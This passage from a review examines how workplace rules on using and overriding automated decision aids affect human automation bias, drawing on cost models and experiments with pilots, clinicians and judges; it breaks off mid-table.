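# How workplace rules on using and overriding automated advice affect automation bias

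## Automation bias and the kinds of workplace rule that bear on it

Automation bias means using automated advice instead of checking other available information. It arises with decision aids, which are programs that give an alert, score, classification or recommendation to the person who formally makes a decision. Examples include programs that warn a doctor that two drugs may interact, score a bank's transactions for fraud, or suggest to an emergency call taker how urgent a call is. In each case, the person can also check other information, such as the patient's chart, the customer's history or the caller's own words.

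The concept of automation bias comes from research on automated cockpits. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described automated cues as becoming "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes this wording as the formal definition. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong automated advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, a doctor prescribes the dose that a program suggests, although the chart on the same screen shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a doctor sees no warning, assumes that the drugs are safe together, and does not check.

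People also make the opposite error, underuse, which means rejecting or ignoring correct automated advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the pairing of the two errors to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to a summary of the human-factors literature in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Much disuse results from alert fatigue, in which people become less attentive to alerts after many have been false or unimportant.

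An override is any decision that differs from the aid's advice, whether it corrects the software's mistake or introduces one of the user's own.

### The bias in a simulated flight task

In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful than they would be without it. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. While using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to press.

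Skitka told the aided group that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and the gauges were always accurate. Anyone who doubted the monitor could therefore check it by looking at another part of the screen. Of the 100 events over the eight flights, the monitor was right about 88, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

On the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. Both groups had the same events and instruments, so the difference came from the aid's presence. Of the six wrong instructions, aided students followed 3.92 on average. Only one aided student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

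The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the monitor was right, aided students made about 11 more correct responses than the others (83.03 against 71.85). Their overall lead was only about five, so they must have made about six fewer correct responses on the other 12 events. If the aid had failed more often and users had behaved in the same way, the gain would have disappeared. An organisation therefore cannot judge its rules by whether the aid helps on average, because the average may be good while staff catch very few of the aid's mistakes.

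The aided students followed the monitor even though they underestimated it. They guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in the monitor does not explain their errors. Their sense of responsibility mattered more. Students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Skitka collected these answers after the flights, so it is unclear whether the attitude or the errors came first. The participants were students earning course credit, and nobody's safety was at stake.

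### How common the bias is and what it varies with

Later studies have tested professionals, mostly in medicine, and their rates of automation bias differ, partly because researchers count different things. The strictest count includes only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the aid's wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with software. The rate of such reversals was about 7%, within the 6–11% range that Rosbach and colleagues take from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

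Studies that count every acceptance of wrong advice report much higher figures. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting those less than the correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The comparison includes no unaided readings, so the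 gap includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the more experienced pathologists depended less on the software, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found that experts and self-confident users were less prone to follow incorrect advice. Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse because the pathologists relied more on the software's number.

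The effort of checking may matter more than how busy people are. Researchers long associated the bias with people doing several tasks at once, as Skitka's students did. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the advice was hard to verify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In one experiment they cite, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, add two factors: knowledge of AI and the complexity of the software's explanations. Explanations often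 made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate.

Some professionals give automated advice little weight. The same pilot study of mostly nurses contrasts its result with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any quality. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while correct suggestions turned a wrong first judgement into a right one in 8.3%. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, and in the third, with civil servants, they were less likely to. Those three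 experiments cast doubt on the idea that people defer more to machines than to other people, but they do not show whether people properly check advice from either source.

Automation bias is well documented but varies widely, and employers control much of what it varies with, including how long a check takes, how much time staff have, and who answers for the result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that automation bias and poor outcomes become more likely when an organisation's goals do not match its rules for using a system.

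### Six kinds of rule

Employers write many different rules about automated advice, and most of them are versions of the six below. The examples are simple illustrations.

| Rule | Example | Failure that the rule mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must act on the advice | A nurse must order a fixed set of tests whenever the software warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Underuse |
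| Staff must justify an override | A doctor who dismisses a drug warning must pick a reason from a list | Underuse through careless dismissal |
| Staff must get approval for an override | A benefits officer needs a manager's signature to depart from a risk score | Underuse, especially where a mistake is costly |
| Staff must meet an adherence target | A call centre expects its staff to follow the software's script on 95% of calls | Underuse and uneven service |
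| Staff must decide first | A radiologist records a reading before the software's marks appear on the scan | Commission errors |
| Staff must sometimes work without the aid | A pilot flies some approaches by hand | Loss of the skill needed to notice the aid's errors |

The first of these is a use mandate, which requires staff to act on the aid's advice or, in a weaker form, only to consult it before deciding as they think best. The difference is large in practice, because a duty to act on the advice shifts most of the decision from staff to the software.

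Software can enforce the second and third rules. A soft stop is an interruption that the user can dismiss, sometimes only after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the user from proceeding against the advice without outside approval. Many workplaces use soft stops for minor warnings and hard stops for a few serious ones.

The first four rules make it harder to depart from the advice than to follow it. That is sensible where the aid is usually right and staff ignore it out of habit or fatigue. But these rules burden good overrides as well as bad ones, because the form or signature is required whether or not the software was right. Such a rule can reduce underuse while increasing commission errors. The last two rules, deciding first and working without the aid, make staff use their own judgement, but they take time and lose some of the aid's benefit. None of the six directly requires staff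 to look for problems the aid has not flagged, though the last two make them look for themselves.

### Why an override rate cannot measure the bias

An organisation that adopts such a rule will want to know whether it worked. The easiest measure to get is usually the override rate, the share of pieces of advice that users override, because software logs it automatically. People may interpret a low rate as blind obedience and a high one as healthy scepticism or alert fatigue, but the rate is not reliable evidence for any of these.

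Suppose an aid issues 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are valid. Team A checks each alert and overrides only the 900 invalid ones. Team B has stopped reading the alerts and overrides 900 at random. Since a tenth of all alerts are valid, about a tenth of team B's overrides will be of valid alerts.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts accepted | 100 | 10 |
| Valid alerts overridden (underuse) | 0 | 90 |
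| Invalid alerts overridden | 900 | 810 |
| Invalid alerts accepted | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

Team A and Team B override alerts at the same rate, but Team A makes no errors and Team B makes 180. Team B wrongly overrides 90 alerts, nine-tenths of those that mattered, and wrongly accepts 90 that didn't.

A little algebra shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are valid, *u* the share of valid alerts that a team overrides, and *c* the share of invalid alerts that it accepts. The override rate is then

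*R* = *p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*).

Both *u*, the share of valid alerts a team overrides, and *c*, the share of invalid alerts it accepts, matter, but the override rate alone can't determine them. When *p*, the share of alerts that are valid, is 0.1, every team whose *u* is nine times its *c* has an override rate of exactly 90%. This includes team A (*u* = 0, *c* = 0), team B (*u* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1), and a team that overrides 45% of valid alerts and accepts 5% of invalid ones.

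The override rate can also change when the staff have not. If the supplier adjusts the aid so that half of its alerts are valid, a faultless team's override rate drops from 90% to 50%. A manager who watched only that figure might conclude that the team had become more compliant. The rate also excludes omission errors, because there is nothing to override when the aid gives no alert.

Overall accuracy is a better measure but still a poor one. Team B makes the right decision on 82% of its alerts (820 of 1,000), which seems respectable even though its members don't read them.

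A proper test therefore uses cases with known right answers, and counts both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe measuring reliance on good and bad outputs separately, and propose doing so in controlled studies with planted errors. Some cases should contain a problem that the aid fails to flag, as six of Skitka's events did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make a related criticism of two common measures. These are the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that users change after seeing its advice, and neither measures whether the agreement or the change was correct.

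The test also needs a comparison with people who did not see the advice, because some people would make the same mistake without it, and attributing those errors to the advice would overstate its effect. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). In another group, the software's suggestions were hidden from the doctors, who still matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant.

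In an easier task, comparing aided and unaided participants can strongly support the opposite conclusion. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns that a simulated aid got wrong, aided participants erred about a third of the time and unaided ones 4% of the time, so the advice accounts for nearly all of the aided participants' errors on those patterns.

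Researchers often obtain their comparison by asking each person for a judgement before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. But recording a judgement first is one of the six workplace rules, so these experiments measure how people behave with that rule already in force. Using a separate unaided group, as in Skitka's flight task, avoids this problem.

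## How a rule changes the choice to check and to override

A rule that demands a form or a signature for an override adds work to overriding the advice but not to accepting it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this extra work affects the choice to override and, as a side effect, the choice to check. It is not a finding about real workplaces. The model assumes a user who weighs the drawbacks of each option sensibly, so any excessive obedience in it comes from the rule and not from a mental shortcut.

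### The decision to override

Suppose that an aid has given its advice, and the user thinks the advice is wrong with probability *p*. Four costs matter:

- *F* is the user's loss from following wrong advice.
- *O* is the user's loss from overriding right advice.
- *c* is the charge for overriding, such as the time a form takes or the awkwardness of asking a manager.
- *a* is the charge for accepting, which is usually zero.

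All four are burdens on the user, such as blame, extra work or distress at harming a patient. The organisation's losses may be larger or smaller.

On average, following the advice costs *a* + *p* × *F*, and overriding it costs *c* + (1 − *p*) × *O*. The user overrides when following would cost more, which is when

*p* > (*O* + *c* − *a*) / (*F* + *O*).

If *F* and *O* are both 10 and there are no charges, the threshold is 0.5, and the user does whatever seems more likely to be right. An override charge of 4 raises the threshold to 0.7. The user will now follow advice that they think is 60% likely to be wrong, because the expected loss is 6 from following and 8 from overriding (4 for the form and 4 for the risk of being mistaken). A charge of 10 raises the threshold to 1, and the user never overrides, because even when they are certain that the advice is wrong, the charge for the form is as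 large as the loss from the mistake.

These are commission errors by people who doubt the advice and follow it anyway. Reminding them that the aid makes mistakes would do little to prevent these errors, since they already suspect the advice is wrong.

### The decision to check

Before any of this, the user has to decide whether to look. Suppose that the aid is wrong with probability *q*, that a user who doesn't check will follow it, and that a check costs *k* and always reveals the truth. When the advice is wrong, checking saves the user the loss *F* and the charge for accepting, but the user must then pay the charge for overriding. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

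*k* < *q* × (*F* + *a* − *c*).

If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, the user will spend up to 1.0 on a check when overriding is free, up to 0.6 when the charge for overriding is 4, and nothing when it is 10. Charging for overrides therefore also discourages checking, because the user gains less by finding a mistake.

Suppose a user receives 100 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong, and loses 0.8 by making each check and 10 by accepting each error. Without an override charge, checking everything is worthwhile because it takes 80 and prevents losses of 100. A charge of 4 per override adds 40, which brings the total to 120, so the user does better to accept all the advice unchecked, and all 10 errors get through. If the user did check and was certain of an error, overriding it would still be worthwhile, because the charge of 4 is less than the loss of 10. A manager who asked only whether staff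 would override an obvious mistake would therefore miss most of the harm.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, derive a similar condition from a more general model. In their model, a worker who catches an error must redo the task, and the effort of redoing it lowers the value of checking just as an override charge does. They also find that tiny differences in the ability to detect errors can lead to sharply different behaviour, so that one worker checks the AI's output while another who is slightly worse at detecting errors passes it on unread.

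Real checks miss some errors, and a check that catches half of them is worth half as much as one that catches them all. As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's readings of chest X-rays, and it implied that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

The incentive to check also shrinks as the aid improves. If only one piece of advice in a hundred is wrong, the limit without any charge is 0.1. A check costing 0.8 would then be worthwhile only if the user lost more than 80 by following wrong advice, compared with 8 when one in ten is wrong. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a related problem the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) explains that under certain payment schemes, the cost of keeping people's effort up can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better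 AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that an organisation may have reason to prefer a less reliable system because it keeps staff more engaged.

### Blame, equal paperwork and a charge on accepting

The table compares an override form with some alternatives, again with *O* = 10 and one piece of advice in ten wrong. *F* is 10 unless the policy protects those who follow the advice.

| Rule | User overrides when *p* is above | Most the user will spend on a check |
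|---|---|---|
| No charges | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Override charge of 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Override charge of 10 | Never overrides | 0 |
| Protection from blame for following (*F* = 4) | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| Protection from blame and an override charge of 4 | Never overrides | 0 |
| Charge of 4 for accepting and for overriding | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Charge of 4 for accepting only | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Protection from blame reduces overriding about as much as the form does, and it discourages checking more than the form does. An organisation can provide this protection by promising not to discipline anyone who followed the system. Liability rules may also provide it, since *Explainability matters* (2025) concludes that following the machine appears to be the legally safer option for doctors. When protection from blame is combined with a modest form, overriding stops altogether.

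Bail decisions in Kentucky provide some evidence of this effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a June 2011 law that recommended release without a money payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Court officers could already tell judges the risk level over the phone, and its calculation did not change, so the main change was the recommendation. A judge could override it by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". Even so, the recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

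Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. This fits the data, but judges would have behaved the same way if they had taken the new law as a statement of what the state wanted. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and the 30–40% figure accounts for the remaining cases.

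Public scrutiny can also discourage people from overriding advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

Requiring equal paperwork for accepting and overriding advice doesn't change the choice to check or to override, because the user loses 4 either way. In the model, the paperwork adds a loss of 400 over 100 pieces of advice and brings no benefit. It makes sense only if having to write a reason makes people think, as in the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), where students had to justify every AI writing suggestion they accepted or rejected.

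A charge on accepting alone encourages both checking and bad overrides. At a threshold of 0.3, the user rejects advice that they think is 60% likely to be right. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested something close to this with 180 people who classified distorted photographs. Participants could accept the AI's answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6p for any correct answer. A second group earned 6p for a correct answer of their own but only 3p for one accepted from the AI.

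The lower pay for accepting the AI's answer cut acceptance from 50.5% to 13.0% of images, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many people in the second group gamed the scheme by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. A third group could earn a bonus for solving an image only if the AI's confidence was low. Its accuracy rose to 65.3% overall, and by about seven percentage points on the images that people classify better than the AI. The overall differences are small, but they suggest that lower pay for accepting works better when it applies only where the AI is weak.

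Embarrassment can make people less likely to accept automated advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on how people want their use of AI to look, participants in the treatment group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but when they overrode it, their own answers were right about 25% of the time.

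### Recommendation-dependent preferences

The closest published theory is McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). Economists usually treat a recommendation as information. McLaughlin and Spiess add that it also sets a default, and that departing from the default can harm the decision-maker personally. They call the preferences of people in this position recommendation-dependent. The harm may come from audits, malpractice claims or bad press. It may also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and may count any result worse than the recommended one as a loss.

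In their main model, the user faces the extra penalty only if the override turns out to be a mistake, as when a judge releases a defendant against advice and the defendant commits a crime. They prove that a larger penalty makes people follow the advice more, or at least no less, and never improves decisions from the organisation's point of view. In some settings, people would make better decisions with no recommendation.

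One of their examples shows how the benefit disappears. The person and the algorithm each have a random number between 0 and 1, and a case is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends caution whenever its number is above 0.5. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the person and the algorithm would each be wrong in 25% of cases on their own. A person who combines the recommendation with their own number is wrong in 12.5%. But a person who dreads being wrong after overriding the algorithm will always follow it, which wastes their own information and brings the error rate back to 25%.

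McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for every override, right or wrong, which is how an override form works. The threshold then rises by the penalty divided by the sum of the two losses. With the numbers above, that is 4/20, the same rise from 0.5 to 0.7. They point out that under a fixed penalty people may follow advice they know for certain is wrong, which never happens when only mistaken overrides are penalized.

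Suppose that an organisation replaces the form with a penalty of 4 for overrides that prove wrong, which raises *O* from 10 to 14. The threshold is then 0.58 instead of 0.7, and the most that the user will spend on a perfect check stays at 1.0, because a user who has confirmed an error won't be penalised for overriding. If checks are unreliable, though, the penalty will still deter some good overrides. The organisation must also be able to find out which overrides were wrong, and often it can't, as when nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have offended.

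In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) propose changing the aid instead of the user's instructions, by withholding some recommendations where the algorithm is unsure. They tested different ways of recommending in an online experiment in which each person made 25 hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. People using it did better than unaided people and better than any of the algorithms alone. But in a review the paper cites, the assisted human performed best in only 16 of 53 articles.

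### What the cost model leaves out

The model assumes that users decide afresh each time how to respond to advice, based on fixed beliefs. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, instead let responsiveness vary with the setting. They define it as the probability that a judge who would have decided differently adopts the recommendation. In their models, it rises as the judge sees recommendations in more cases, and falls as the judge sees more "high risk" warnings or more mistakes. They drew these assumptions from psychology and did not measure the effects. If the assumptions are right, a trial that shows advice in half of all cases may underestimate how often people will follow it once a rule requires showing it in every case.

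People who never check an aid's advice do not learn how often it is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, because they verify selectively and explore too little. An override charge that stops people checking can make this worse. The organisation also loses the corrections that might have shown that the charge was too high.

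Habit and limited attention can make a form either more or less useful. A form may help someone with alert fatigue simply by interrupting them. But time pressure makes forms more harmful than the model suggests, because two minutes spent justifying one override leave two minutes less for checking the next case. With a full queue, the worker may have no time to check even when a check would be worthwhile.

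The burden a rule adds can also change over time. Writing a reason may add a burden of 4 in the first week and almost nothing once staff have a stock phrase to paste in. The rule then no longer deters careless overrides, and the reasons staff give are boilerplate. The model also leaves out omission errors, which a burden on either response does not directly affect.

### When a high override charge is right

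A penalty for overriding automated advice can improve decisions only if users misjudge their own uncertainty or bear different losses from the organisation. Otherwise, any penalty makes decisions worse.

The user and the organisation may want different things. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that following the advice more often can then improve decisions from the organisation's point of view. In Kentucky, the legislature wanted different bail decisions, whatever judges believed about the risks. Judges had been granting lenient bail in 32% of cases, while the new law recommended it for the 90% of cases at low or moderate risk.

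Overconfidence is the other reason. Imagine 100 yes-or-no decisions on which the aid is right 90 times and the user alone would be right 80 times. They disagree on 20, and the aid is right on 15 of those. A user who overrides at every disagreement gets 80% right, so banning overrides would raise accuracy to 90%. But suppose the user feels sure in only six of the 20 disagreements and is right in five of those six. Overriding in just those six gives 94%. A moderate charge could produce that result by deterring the doubtful overrides but not the confident ones, while a prohibitive charge would deter both and leave accuracy at 90%.

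Whether a rule should strongly discourage overrides depends on whether users' confidence is a reliable sign that they are right. Doing so is justified when the aid is more accurate than the user even in cases where the user has seen the advice and still wants to depart from it. An aid that is more accurate on average may not be more accurate in those cases, so the organisation has to examine the overrides.

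Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. Making overrides harder for every judge would probably have improved the decisions of that 90%, but it might have worsened those of the other 10%.

An organisation with an aid that good could also stop asking people to decide the cases that the aid handles best. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost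 nothing.

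## Making staff answerable for results and telling them to check

An organisation that wants staff to catch an automated aid's mistakes can let them override it freely but hold them accountable for their decisions. Under outcome accountability, staff answer for how a decision turned out, while under process accountability they answer for how they reached it, for example by showing which records they consulted.

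Employers use the word "accountable" for different arrangements. Some only issue a responsibility notice, a general statement that the user is responsible for the final decision. Others arrange a review, so the user expects a particular person to look at the decision and perhaps ask for an explanation. Some go further and assign personal blame, so the user loses pay, standing or a job when a decision proves wrong. Wilkins's (2019) thesis on how people work with automation, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain one's actions to others. By these definitions, a notice creates responsibility even if nobody ever asks the user for an explanation.

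### Why answering for a decision might lead to checking

The model in the previous section gives one reason to expect that making users answerable for results will lead them to check more. Suppose it raises their loss from 10 to 15 for either mistake, following wrong advice or overriding right advice. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, the most effort a user will put into a check rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The user still overrides only when the probability that the advice is wrong exceeds 0.5, because both mistakes have become worse by the same amount. Accountability for results also offsets part of the harm from an override form. If the form adds a burden of 4 to each override, the user will put up to 1.1 into a check, compared with 0.6 without accountability.

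This effect, like the incentive to check itself, shrinks as the aid improves. If only one piece of advice in a hundred is wrong, the extra blame raises the limit by 0.05. But an average penalty of 0.5 for skipping the check raises the limit by 0.5, however rare the aid's errors are. In theory, process accountability therefore suits a very accurate aid better.

A manager usually sees only traces of a check, such as an opened file or a ticked box, and staff can produce those without thinking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a protocol for accountants, warns that mandatory verification can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. Holding staff accountable for results avoids this problem, but only where someone eventually learns whether the decision was right.

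Psychologists offer another reason to expect more checking. People who must justify their views to an audience whose opinion they don't know tend to examine the evidence closely and look for flaws in their own reasoning before anyone else can. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the audience. At work, people usually know the audience, which is often the manager who introduced the software.

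Researchers have found that holding people accountable for outcomes tends to worsen their judgement, but Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found a benefit in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for outcomes, process, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and accountability for outcomes led to more accurate forecasts than accountability for process. The experiment did not test reliance on automated advice. Tournament forecasters also get clear results to learn from, which a benefits officer or a parole board may never get.

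### Experiments with students and pilots

The most direct support comes from a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability lowered automation bias, and Wilkins reports that participants made fewer omission errors as well as fewer commission errors. A likely explanation is that participants could improve their accuracy or overall performance only by watching the instruments themselves. Making staff accountable for speed would not give them this reason to check.

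Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 undergraduates to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. This suggests accountable students were better at resisting a poor aid. However, rejecting correct advice can also cause identification errors, so the result is only indirect evidence of less automation bias. Each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had about 13 students.

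In a literature review, Wilkins found only these two experiments on accountability in work with automation. Wilkins also noted that nobody knew how long the effects last, because most of the experiments were short. A student who expects to explain a single session may respond differently from a nurse who has worked under the same policy for three years.

The evidence from professional pilots is weaker, although it can look similar in summary. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes paired experiments with students and commercial pilots in simulated flights. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the result similarly. But this result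 concerns how accountable participants thought they were. When the researchers imposed accountability on pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance.

The link with pilots' own sense of accountability is only a correlation, found when the researchers later compared pilots by what they reported about themselves. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Pilots who had caught several of the automation's errors may also have been readier to report a strong sense of accountability. Random assignment rules out such explanations, but the researchers could randomly assign only the external demands, which are also all that an employer can write into a policy. Those demands had no clear effect, perhaps because they added little for people who already answer for every flight.

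When describing their own decisions, the pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. Staff may therefore sincerely describe checks they never made when a manager reviews their decisions by asking what they checked.

### Telling people to verify, and adding a second person

Many organisations instruct staff to verify the aid's output, or have two people watch it. Skitka tested both measures in a second study for NASA, using the same simulated flight task. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The automated monitor again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

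Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the monitor's instructions against the other instruments, while another learned that they must check every instruction. A third group was also told to check every instruction, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the monitor.

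| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the training about errors made a significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the normal training, but crews who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Neither the order to check nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect by itself. The prompt appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so students couldn't use it to decide which ones to check more closely.

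Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, even though Skitka had told both members that they were responsible for monitoring. This may be because people often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, which Skitka cites, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes as when they worked alone. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a second person who has no other work and records a separate judgement.

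No combination of crew size, training and prompt significantly changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Staff can follow an instruction to verify advice when advice arrives, but when the aid gives none, they have to remember to check without a cue. Training one group to do this did not significantly reduce its omission errors.

Later experiments support the finding that telling people about errors works better than ordering them to be careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave 175 students a simulated AI that helped them classify tissue samples. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third nothing about its accuracy. Students told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions than those told the accuracy rate, although the two statements mean the same. The error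 warning also made students less likely to repeat the AI's systematic mistake after the researchers removed the AI. In a later experiment, though, people given the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

A warning may also reduce trust without improving judgement. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested ways of telling people about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The messages lowered trust in the chatbots, but only people who already had accurate knowledge of AI became more confident in deciding when to rely on them. Someone who learns only that a system can be wrong still has to work out whether it is wrong in a particular case.

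### Statements that the human is responsible

Policies on AI often state that the human user remains responsible for the decision. This may settle who answers to a court or regulator, but it is often also meant as a safeguard, on the assumption that people who know they are responsible will check the AI's advice.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption in personnel selection. Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard that showed a suitability score, information on each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and a conversation between the applicant and a chatbot. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, the study had 93 participants, who had to open more detailed screens to verify the dashboard's overview. The researchers told some participants that the system could make errors, reminded others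 that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest general information.

Participants who had learned about system errors checked more thoroughly, but to the researchers' surprise, those reminded of their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this is again a correlation. Vicente and Matute cite the experiment among studies that have not clearly shown that information about errors protects people's decisions from wrong advice.

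Liu and Wu (2026) ran a similar test in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, and analysed results from 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2, and could revise the first answer if the two differed. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

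| Responsibility rule | Correct final diagnoses |
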